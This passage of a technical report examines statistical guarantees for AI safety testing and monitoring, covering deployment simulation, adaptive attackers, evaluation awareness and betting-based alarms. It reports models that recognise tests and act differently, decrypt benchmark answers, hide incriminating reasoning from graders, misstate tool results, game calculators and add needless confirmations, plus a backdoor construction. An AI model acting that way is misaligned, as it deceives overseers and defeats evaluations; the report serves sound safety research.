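The first term is the average loss the new setting would have had on the cases collected at the old setting. The term $c$ allows for sampling error. The last term allows for people's reaction to lower caution, where $\tau$ is an upper limit on how fast that reaction can raise the expected loss.

Suppose the target $\alpha$ is 2%, $c$ is 0.5 percentage points and $\tau$ is 0.1. Moving from 1 to 0.9 adds one percentage point for the reaction. If a setting of 0.9 would have let through 0.5% harmful payments in the cases collected under full review, the total including $c$ is exactly 2%, and the developer may move to 0.9. The developer then collects fresh cases at 0.9, which include the reaction to that setting, and repeats the calculation. The process stops when the possible steps become too small. With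 a chosen probability, every setting along the way meets the target.

Li and colleagues make four assumptions:

- More caution never increases the loss on any case.
- Some setting has zero loss, so there is a safe place to start.
- Each round supplies new i.i.d. cases, with their outcomes, from the deployment that the current setting produces.
- The chosen $\tau$ is larger than the true sensitivity.

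They acknowledge that the true sensitivity is usually unknown and suggest choosing $\tau$ from knowledge of the field. Their sensitivity measures changes in the distribution of losses rather than in all the data, so it is less demanding than Mahrous and Di Pietro's $L$. For example, it doesn't count a change in the layout of suppliers' invoices that has no effect on how often harm occurs.

The payment gate meets the second assumption only because its loss excludes reviewed payments. If the employer also counts harmful payments that a bored reviewer approves, there may be no setting with zero loss. Strict targets also slow progress. With a target of 0.1% and $\tau=0.1$, each round of deployment can reduce caution by at most 0.01, even with no harmful payments and unlimited data, so reducing it by 0.1 takes at least ten rounds.

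### Pedestrians and vehicles that react to a planner

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues widen their safety radius in the same way before each change of driving policy, with the allowance in metres. They derive the allowance from limits on how the car and the pedestrian move. Any small change in the current positions or controls can change the next position by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Applying these limits step by step to the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, shows how far the path can differ between the old policy and the new one. The allowance grows with the length of the run if one step's deviation can carry over undiminished to the next, and exponentially if deviations can amplify, so long runs permit only small changes of policy.

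The method needs an initial radius that is already safe, such as 2 metres. If the runs show that pedestrians deviate by less than that, the car can use a smaller radius in the next round. Safety holds with high confidence in every round, including those before the process settles. The researchers give conditions under which the radius and the policy converge, and demonstrate the method on a car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter.

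Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, study vehicles or robots that plan around each other. They start with a planner that keeps no safety margin, calibrate a margin from its runs, deploy the planner with that margin and recalibrate once the others have reacted. One sensitivity measures how much the margin changes when the paths change, and another measures how much the paths change when the margin changes. If their product is below 1, the process converges to a single margin. For example, sensitivities of 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.72, so each round shrinks the remaining distance to that margin by at least 28%. In simulations with two and three agents, success rates were up to 9.6% higher than with other conformal methods. The safety guarantee that Binny and Dixit seek applies to the final margin, so it gives less assurance about the rounds before convergence.

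A calibrated margin can make a controller unsafe even when no person or other system reacts to it. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* describes a machine that must keep its position above zero but is controlled using a model that has the direction of the controls reversed. In the calibration runs, a constant push moves the machine away from zero, so every run is safe even though the model's errors are large. A controller that allows for those errors pushes harder in the direction the model treats as safe, which drives the machine below zero. The calibration runs did not reveal this danger because the controller used in them never pushed in that direction.

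### Replaying old conversations with a new model

There is no such limit for conversations, so the main evidence about language models comes from Deployment Simulation, the replay method that Williams and colleagues used for OpenAI's models. They sample user messages uniformly from recent conversations and keep the part of each conversation up to that message, called the *prefix*. The new model then writes only the next reply. A separate model grades the replies for misbehaviour, both in the simulation and after release.

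The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on 6 March 2026, before release. They improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across forecasts for several models. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would have been 15 or 6.7. OpenAI adds that errors in the tail can be roughly ten times larger. The table shows three of the better and three of the worse forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

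| Behaviour | Previous model, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting facts it had reason to doubt | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
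| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted that tool misstatements would triple, which nobody could have learned from the old model's rate. Overall, its 20 forecasts didn't beat the previous model's rates ($p=0.66$), but they did better on large changes, which matter more. Among the 11 behaviours whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation was closer to the new rate than the old rate was for eight. For the other three, it predicted a fall and the rate rose. Twelve of the 20 forecasts were too low, so a developer can't treat them as cautious estimates.

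OpenAI also says the method can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. An assistant that sends a million replies a day could show such a behaviour almost five times a day, and the simulation still wouldn't give a usable estimate of how often it occurs.

### Separating simulation error from changes in prompts

After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues used two comparisons to find where the errors came from. They first ran the model on prefixes from its own deployment and compared the result with its measured rates. The prompts and the model were the same on both sides, so any difference came from the simulated environment. They then compared GPT-5.4's simulated behaviour on its own prefixes with its behaviour on prefixes from GPT-5.2, so that only the prompts differed. From these comparisons, they traced the largest errors mainly to the environment and calculated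 the 2.5-fold figure for the change in prompts.

That figure is some of the best available evidence on how much a new model changes what people send it, and for these behaviours the effect was modest. It also includes changes the model didn't cause, such as effects of the season and the news. A further experiment also suggests a modest effect. The researchers replaced the recent prefixes with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024 from users of much older models, and the average error rose only from 1.75 to 2.44 times.

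Still, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products, and people had little reason to use them differently. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do. The first release of an agent that can make payments would be such a change.

### What an old prefix leaves out

The old model wrote part of every prefix that contains an earlier exchange. When a user's fifth message answers the old model's fourth reply, it reflects that reply's tone, mistakes and refusals. Suppose the old model refused a request and the user gave up. The user might have asked for something worse if a new model had complied, but no old conversation contains that next request.

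The simulation also stops after one new reply, so it can't show how users respond to the new model or how the new model handles their response. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates. This result is reassuring for chat, where each reply is graded separately, but less so for an agent whose harmful action may come 40 steps after its first unusual one.

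In the notation of Performative Risk Control, the method estimates $\hat R(\text{old},\text{new})$, the new system's loss on data from the old system's deployment. A safety bound would also need the allowances for sampling error and for people's reaction. The 2.5-fold figure suggests how large the allowance for people's reaction might be between two similar chat models, but it comes from one comparison, and the next could show a larger effect.

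### Signs of a test, tools and later releases

Real conversations also look real to the model, which matters because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or ordinary use.

| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | 5.4% | 0.12% |
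| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Traditional evaluations | 98.9–100% | 0.8–76% |

The judgments seemed to depend mostly on obvious format features, such as exam-style questions. A new model that continues an older model's conversation might also notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. This comparison didn't test for that, because GPT-5.2 continued conversations from its own deployment.

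Agents pose a harder problem because their tools depend on files and services that keep changing, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with the company's coding agent, Codex. At first, a model that compared a real continuation with a simulated one picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The original conversation helps less when the new model takes a very different path, which is when a developer most needs an accurate simulation. The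 imitator also simulates only tools, so the office agent's developer would still have to simulate the people who approve its payments.

OpenAI has continued to use the method. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it forecast that the model would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most of the categories it tracked for internal coding work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI presents this result as a signal about risk within the company, not as a direct measure of safety for customers, who use the model differently.

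The flags depended on graders reading each model's reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Part of the 53% could therefore reflect what the graders could see rather than what Astra did. Checking the forecast after release with the same graders wouldn't separate the two explanations.

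## Attackers who search for failures and models that recognise tests

Replaying conversations and recalibrating after release both work only if the deployment distribution stays the same long enough for a developer to sample it. Attackers change that distribution by choosing inputs that cause harm and switching to new ones when the developer blocks the old ones. A model that recognises tests can cause a similar problem even without an attacker, if it behaves differently in cases it classifies as real use.

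### Average inputs and worst inputs

A bound from random tests is an *average-case* claim, which limits the failure rate over a distribution of inputs. Protection against attackers usually requires a *worst-case* claim, which limits the failure rate on every input an attacker could send. If $P$ is the test distribution, $h(x)$ the probability of harm on input $x$, and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of inputs open to the attacker, the two claims are

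$$\sum_x P(x)\,h(x)\le b\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{x\in\mathcal{A}}h(x)\le b.$$

Suppose the office agent forwards confidential files whenever an email combines certain features, and one email in 100,000 has that combination under the test distribution. A test of 3,000 emails has a 97% chance of containing none. The developer's 0.1% bound is correct, since the true rate is 0.001%. But an attacker who finds one such email can send it repeatedly, so nearly all of the attacker's emails cause the failure. The likelihood ratio is about 100,000, so even a developer who knew the true rate would get a bound of 100,000 × 0.001% = 100%.

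An attacker who tried emails at random would need 100,000 attempts on average. Searching can be much faster. Suppose the failure requires five independent features, each present in one email in ten, and the agent's replies reveal when an email has one of them. The attacker can then find the features one at a time, in about ten attempts each, or about 50 in total. If attackers later send 1% of the emails the agent receives, and each of theirs triggers the failure, the harm rate is at least 1%, a thousand times the rate in testing.

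Counting whole red-team campaigns as trials covers this kind of search only if real attackers put in the same effort as the testers. Even a random search finds the failure in 0.1% of 100-email campaigns, 9.5% of 10,000-email campaigns and 95% of 300,000-email campaigns.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) both found that defences which rarely failed on fixed sets of attacks often failed once attackers adapted to them. This adaptation is a performative shift, but a developer can't put a useful limit on its size in advance. If the developer blocks the one email that works and attackers switch to another, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of emails is 1, even if the change to the agent was small. An allowance for gradual reactions,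 like the one for pedestrians, doesn't cover a jump that large.

### Certificates for a declared set of changes

Research on image classifiers did produce worst-case guarantees, of a limited kind. In *randomised smoothing*, the system adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for this method. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_1$ a lower confidence limit on the probability of the most common answer, and $p_2$ an upper limit on the probability of the runner-up. The answer then stays the same under any change to the image smaller than

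$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_1=0.9$ and $p_2=0.1$, the radius is 0.64 on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Within that radius, an attacker could change one value by 0.64, or change all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image equally, by less than half a brightness level each.

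The certificate still depends on random sampling, but the tester generates the noise, so the samples are independent and the zero-failure bound applies directly. If 3,000 noisy copies all get the answer that the tester named beforehand, that answer has a probability of at least 99.9% at 95% confidence, and the radius is 1.55. Ten times as many copies would raise the radius only to 1.86. The only assumption needed about the attacker is that their change stays within the radius.

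That exception matters a lot for the office agent, because an attacker can completely reword an email without changing its meaning, add an attachment or write from a new address. None of these is a small numerical change to a fixed image. Even within the radius, the certificate guarantees only that the classifier's answer won't change, not that it is correct. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies slow prediction and certification as the method's main weakness. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure.

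Each certificate also covers only one image. A developer who reports that 60% of test images have a certificate is making an average-case claim about images and needs the linking assumption to apply it to deployment.

A worst-case claim is more useful when other software keeps attackers within the declared set. Suppose the office agent's payment tool accepts only forms that name one of 40 approved suppliers and one of 12 payment types, with no free text. The developer can then test all 480 possible forms. But because the agent's outputs are partly random, bounding the failure rate on any one form at 0.1% still requires about 3,000 runs of that form without a failure.

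### Recognising a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It prevents a bound from carrying over to deployment only if the model also acts differently when it recognises a test. Evidence that a model recognises tests is therefore not enough to show that the bound won't hold in deployment.

There is strong evidence that models can recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 evaluation transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. The probability that a model scored a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best. All 12 models predate Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

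The models were responding partly to writing style. All six models in one comparison rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and the writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. The effect remained when Li and colleagues had each model rewrite up to nine of the last messages. A new model could therefore rate a replayed conversation as more test-like because an older model wrote part of it, although GPT-5.2 rated its own replayed conversations as no more test-like than real ones.

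Li and colleagues asked the models directly, but a model that can answer correctly might never consider the question unprompted. Reading what a model writes doesn't reliably show whether it has recognised a test either. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for an internal signal of this awareness in six open models. They compared the models' activations after prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and used the difference to classify new prompts. At the best layer, the signal separated tests from ordinary conversations with a score above 0.7 for every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the correlation between the internal signal and stated awareness never exceeded 0.19.

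### Behaving differently in a test

A model can mention being tested much more often without behaving better. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) tracked its o3 model through part of its capabilities training, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%. In a scenario where the model could lie to a safety board about its survey answers, it reasoned increasingly about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended near its starting level. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that the abilities to recognise a test, act on that recognition and control it vary independently.

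Other results do show a change. For the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in a test environment that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in 7% when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The results came from a couple of days' work, and peralice describes them as very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws, so its good behaviour may have been specific to obvious traps.

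If the rate falls from 34% to 7%, a developer who measured only the lower rate would underestimate harm nearly fivefold. Evaluations can also overestimate harm. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable production situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the evaluation's purpose.

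Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. This may also explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the added line described what the benchmark measured as well as identifying it as a benchmark.

The purpose a model attributed to a test also affected its behaviour in other studies. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with risky requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of instruction-following than when it treated them as a test of its boundaries. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, likewise observe that a model that recognises a test may try to pass it, or may comply more readily with harmful requests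 because nothing real seems to be at stake. Recognising a capability test can inflate the score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

A developer can't fix this by discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add a harmless annotation more often in test-like settings, then removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning. The annotation rates in test and use still differed by 7 percentage points in the main model and 65 in a smaller one.

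Developers now look inside the model as well, but the published figures still omit information that a safety argument needs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic reports the model's test results. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge using interpretability tools found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

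The missing information could be about the important cases. If the office agent's developer set aside the same share of 3,000 clean episodes because the agent recognised them as tests, the remaining 1,710 would support a bound of about 0.18%, but only for the kinds of situation that the agent didn't treat as tests. If most of the episodes that offered an opportunity for serious harm were among those set aside, the developer would have little evidence about how the agent handles such opportunities in real use. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

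### How wrong a black-box test can be

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how large the error can be when a tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs. The theorem has four premises:

1. Some context is rare in tests and common in use. Its probability is at most $\varepsilon$ under the test distribution and at least $\delta$ under the deployment distribution.
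2. There are two possible models, one safe and one unsafe. They behave identically outside this context and completely differently within it.
3. Within the context, the unsafe model's average loss differs from its loss elsewhere by $L$, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. The tester draws $m$ independent cases from the test distribution and has no cases from deployment.

Whatever method the tester uses to estimate the loss in deployment, the expected error for at least one of the two models is then at least

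$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

The last factor is the probability that the rare context never comes up in the test. If it never does, then by the second premise both models produce the same kind of record, and the tester can't tell which one produced it. The models' losses in deployment differ by at least $\delta L$, so no estimate can be close to both.

Suppose the context has a probability of 0.00001 in tests and 0.2 in use, the unsafe agent always does harm in it, and the safe agent never does harm. With 3,000 tests, the chance of missing the context is 97%, and the expected error is at least

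$$\frac{0.2\times1}{4}\times0.99999^{3{,}000}\approx0.049,$$

or 4.9 percentage points. The true figure is worse, because the proof gives away a factor of two. When the records are identical, the tester must give the same estimate for both agents, and any number is at least 10 points away from 0% and 20% on average.

| Independent tests | Chance of missing the context | Lower bound on expected error |
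|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 97% | 4.9 points |
| 30,000 | 74% | 3.7 points |
| 100,000 | 37% | 1.8 points |
| 300,000 | 5% | 0.2 points |

This doesn't contradict the zero-failure bound, because the unsafe agent's failure rate under the test distribution is 0.001%, which is below the bound of 0.1%. The total variation distance between test and deployment is about 0.2, so a developer who knew that distance would get a correct deployment bound of 20.1%. The theorem applies to a developer who doesn't know the distance and can't learn it from the test.

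This can happen even if the model doesn't deceive anyone. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow. A customer in a snowy region drives in snow on nearly every trip, so $\delta$ is close to 1. The car can't recognise a test, and it causes harm because it handles snow poorly. If one test drive in 100,000 had snow, testing on 3,000 drives would leave an expected error of at least 24 percentage points.

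Snow is easy to fix because a tester who thinks of it can go and drive in it. Evaluation awareness is harder to fix because the relevant context may be whatever distinguishes real use from any test. For instance, the office agent's developer won't let a test move real money. If the agent can tell a working bank account from a fake one, $\varepsilon$ is zero, and the lower bound stays at 5 points however many tests the developer runs.

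### Changing the premises

Srivastava says that the theorem concerns models constructed to be as hard to test as possible, and doesn't imply that typical trained models behave this way. The theorem also assumes perfectly identical behaviour outside the rare context, which is a demanding premise. Fable 5.2 still took the shortcut in 7% of runs when told about the benchmark, so testers would have been able to distinguish it from a model that never does. The six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study behaved worse in tests than in use, which is the opposite of what a developer fears. The theorem shows that a clean black-box test can't rule out a large gap between behaviour in tests and in use, but it doesn't show how often such gaps occur.

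The bound is also much weaker if the tester can choose the inputs instead of drawing them at random. Srivastava's bound for this case is $\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$, which with the same numbers is about 0.0002 percentage points. In that construction, the harmful inputs are scattered at random, so users encounter them as rarely as testers do. To get a large gap against a tester who searches, Srivastava uses cryptography. The model misbehaves only on inputs that contain a valid code, and somebody in deployment has the key for making such codes. A tester without the key can't feasibly find one. This fits a planted backdoor better than a flaw that arose in ordinary training.

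A tester with access to the model's internals can change the premises more directly, because they may be able to make the model treat a test as real. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which nobody had trained in this way. When Anthropic suppressed the model's stated awareness of being tested, it sometimes became more likely to take misaligned actions. In effect, the adjustment raises $\varepsilon$, but the tester is then measuring an altered model. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of Qwen3-32B too far, some of its replies were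 empty.

A tester can also use a *probe*, a detector that reads the model's activations and flags the rare context. Srivastava calculates how many cases the tester needs from testing and from deployment to estimate the deployment loss. With a probe that catches 85% of occurrences and gives false alarms on 5% of other cases, the tester needs about 62,000 of each to estimate the loss to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. This calculation takes the loss within the rare context from the test cases, but with $\varepsilon=0.00001$, 62,000 test cases would contain that context less than once on average. The probe could still help by finding examples in deployment traffic that the developer can turn into tests.

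Testing on deployment traffic is also the simplest way to avoid the theorem's conclusion. If the context makes up 20% of real use, 14 randomly chosen deployment episodes have a 96% chance of including it, while a similar chance would take about 300,000 episodes from the test distribution. This requires the trial users to resemble later ones and the developer to recognise harm when it occurs. The harmful context would appear about three times on average in those 14 episodes and would cause real harm unless someone reviewed the agent's actions before they took effect.

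## Monitoring methods that do not need independent data

A developer who monitors the office agent in use gets evidence from the right distribution, but the episodes depend on each other because the agent remembers past tasks, colleagues learn what it lets through, and attackers change their emails. Monitoring can allow for this by using $p_t$, the probability that episode $t$ is harmful given everything that happened in the earlier episodes. This probability may change from one episode to the next, and the developer tests the claim that it never exceeds 0.1%.

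### A test as a betting game

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes a statistical test as a series of bets against a hypothesis. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each outcome before seeing it, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. The stake carries over from one bet to the next and can never fall below zero. If the hypothesis is true, no strategy makes money on average, so a large stake is evidence against it.

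Write $M_t$ for the stake after episode $t$. The odds are fair or unfavourable to the gambler if

$$\mathbb{E}[M_t\mid\text{history up to } t-1]\le M_{t-1}.$$

*Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, then limits the chance that the stake ever gets large:

$$P(M_t\ge c\text{ for some }t)\le\frac1c.$$

To see why, suppose the gambler quits when the stake reaches 20. The average stake on quitting is at most 1. If the stake reached 20 in more than 5% of games, those games alone would bring the average above 20 × 5% = 1.

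Because the inequality covers all times at once, it gives an *anytime-valid test*, whose error-rate guarantee holds however often the developer checks the data and whenever they stop. Ordinary tests don't have this guarantee. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) reran a standard test at the 5% level after each new observation, and the test raised a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

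### An alarm for the office agent

Suppose the developer wants an alarm if the harm rate is nearer 1% than 0.1%. The best bet multiplies the stake by the probability of the outcome at 1%, divided by its probability at 0.1%. A harmful episode multiplies the stake by 0.01/0.001 = 10, and a harmless one by 0.99/0.999 ≈ 0.991. If $p_t$ is exactly 0.1%, the average multiplier is

$$0.001\times10+0.999\times\frac{0.99}{0.999}=1,$$

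and if $p_t$ is lower, the average is below 1. An alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding while the claim is true.

A single harmful episode can't set off the alarm, because the stake reaches at most 10, but two within the first 179 episodes can. If the second comes in episode 179, the stake reaches 20.15. If it comes in episode 180, the stake reaches only 19.97, which is too low to trigger the alarm. If the true rate of harmful episodes is 1%, the alarm takes at least 213 episodes on average to go off.

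The absence of an alarm is weak evidence of safety. At any constant rate of harm below about 0.39%, the stake tends to shrink, so an agent that does harm three times as often as claimed may never trigger the alarm. The developer can improve on this by splitting the initial stake between bets on several rates, such as 0.3%, 1% and 5%, and adding up the results.

A long clean record also delays the alarm. After 1,000 harmless episodes, the stake is about 0.0001, and it would take six harmful episodes in quick succession to reach the alarm threshold of 20. The *Shiryaev–Roberts procedure* avoids this by starting a new bet at every episode and adding up all the stakes. With a threshold of 20,000, three harmful episodes in quick succession would be enough after the same clean record. However, the chance of ever having a false alarm is no longer limited to 5%, and the guarantee is instead that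 the first false alarm takes at least 20,000 episodes on average.

### When the agent influences its next case

The calculation of the average multiplier used only $p_t$. Suppose a message the agent sends in episode 40 leads a colleague to give it a harder task in episode 41. The two episodes are dependent, but if the chance of harm in episode 41 given that message is at most 0.1%, the bet remains fair or unfavourable and Ville's inequality still applies.

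If the agent's influence pushes $p_t$ above 0.1%, the claim is false and the alarm should sound. For example, the agent that copies entries from its log has a harm rate of 0.1% while the log is clean and 5% after its first harmful episode. If that episode is the 1,000th, the alarm sounds after five more harmful episodes, about 100 episodes later.

The bet can also run in the opposite direction and support a claim of safety. Let the stake grow by a factor of $1/(1-p_t)$ after each harmless episode and fall to zero after a harmful one. Nobody knows $p_t$, but this bet is fair whatever its value, so Ville's inequality applies. With 95% probability the stake never reaches 20, and if all $n$ episodes are clean, this means that

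$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1-p_t}<20,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}p_t<\frac{\ln20}{n}.$$

For 3,000 episodes the limit is again 0.1%, but it no longer requires independence. It now bounds the average of the probabilities $p_t$ that the agent faced along this particular path. If the 3,000 episodes are 30 tasks run 100 times each, and repeats always have the same outcome, then $p_t$ is zero for every repeat of a task that went well. The average over all 3,000 episodes is below 0.1%, but a new task resembles a first attempt, and the average over the 30 first attempts could be nearly 10%.

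By the same argument, testers can choose each case based on earlier results. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) let an auditor bet that a system performs below some standard on whichever group of inputs looks weakest. Sometimes about 20 cases were enough to reach a conclusion. A win shows that at least one sizeable group falls below the standard. It doesn't show the average performance over all users, because the auditor looked for hard cases.

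### Adaptive conformal inference

A developer can also respond to errors automatically. Ordinary conformal prediction calibrates its threshold once, for a fixed error target $\alpha$. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed target with a working level $\alpha_t$ that changes after every case:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t).$$

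Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the prediction set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a target of 10% and $\gamma=0.005$, each miss lowers the working level by 0.45 percentage points, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises it by 0.05 points, so nine successes cancel one miss.

Let $N_T$ be the number of misses in the first $T$ cases. If the starting level $\alpha_1$ is at most 50%, this number stays close to its target $\alpha T$:

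$$|N_T-\alpha T|\;\le\;1+\frac{1-\alpha_1}{\gamma}.$$

The proof uses no probability. If the level $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the next prediction set contains every answer and can't miss, so the level rises. If it exceeds 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the level falls. The level therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Since it moves by $\gamma(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$ at each step, the sum of the differences $\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t$ can't get large. This bound holds for any sequence, including one chosen by an attacker who watches the prediction sets or one shaped by the agent's own actions.

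With the numbers above and a starting level of 10%, the right-hand side is 181. After 1,000 cases the share of misses could still be 18 percentage points from the target, and it is guaranteed to be within one point only after 18,100 cases. In practice the method often does much better. Gibbs and Candès simulated the 2020 US election night with counties reporting from east to west. A fixed level lost coverage whenever the results moved to a new time zone, while the adaptive level kept local coverage near 90%. The adaptive level also performed well on all 12 stocks they tested, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

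The guarantee is easy to satisfy. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives a method that ignores the data and outputs the largest possible set 90% of the time and the smallest possible set the other 10%. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) gives one that spaces full and empty sets evenly, so that the error count returns exactly to its target at the end of each cycle. For the office agent, nine requests in ten would get a set of all four types and the tenth would get an empty set. Long-run coverage would be 90%, but none of the sets would be useful.

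A method that does use the data can also meet the bound and still be unsafe, for example if all its misses fall on the 10% of requests that involve payments.

In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (November 2026), Gui, Barber and Ma identify another drawback. Over a million independent cases, sets with exactly 90% coverage would typically finish about 300 misses above or below the expected 100,000 by chance. Adaptive conformal inference with $\gamma=0.005$ must finish within 181, so it has to make some sets too large or too small to offset chance deviations. Its coverage therefore keeps fluctuating from case to case even when nothing is drifting. They prove that a looser requirement avoids most of this problem. If the permitted deviation of the average shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt T$, a method can meet the requirement on every sequence and still match the error rate of ordinary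 split conformal prediction, up to a constant factor, when the data are independent. Their method uses the ordinary sets and overrides them only when the long-run limit would otherwise be exceeded.

### Tracking the risk of a deployed model

Adaptive conformal inference changes the output but never announces that something is wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed an alarm that sounds only when a change does damage. It compares two limits:

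- an upper confidence limit on the model's average loss before deployment, from a fixed sample of labelled cases
- a lower confidence limit on its average loss since deployment, which holds at all times at once.

The alarm sounds when the second limit exceeds the first by more than a chosen tolerance. If each limit has an error allowance of 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

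In one experiment, the researchers gave an image classifier distorted pictures of handwritten digits and tolerated a rise of up to 10 percentage points in the error rate. Only shifting the digits sideways or vertically consistently raised it by more than that, although to a person this looks like the mildest distortion. In another experiment, they added fog to photographs, and only the thickest fog consistently reduced the coverage of the prediction sets by more than the tolerated five percentage points. An alarm for any change in the images would also have gone off in harmless cases.

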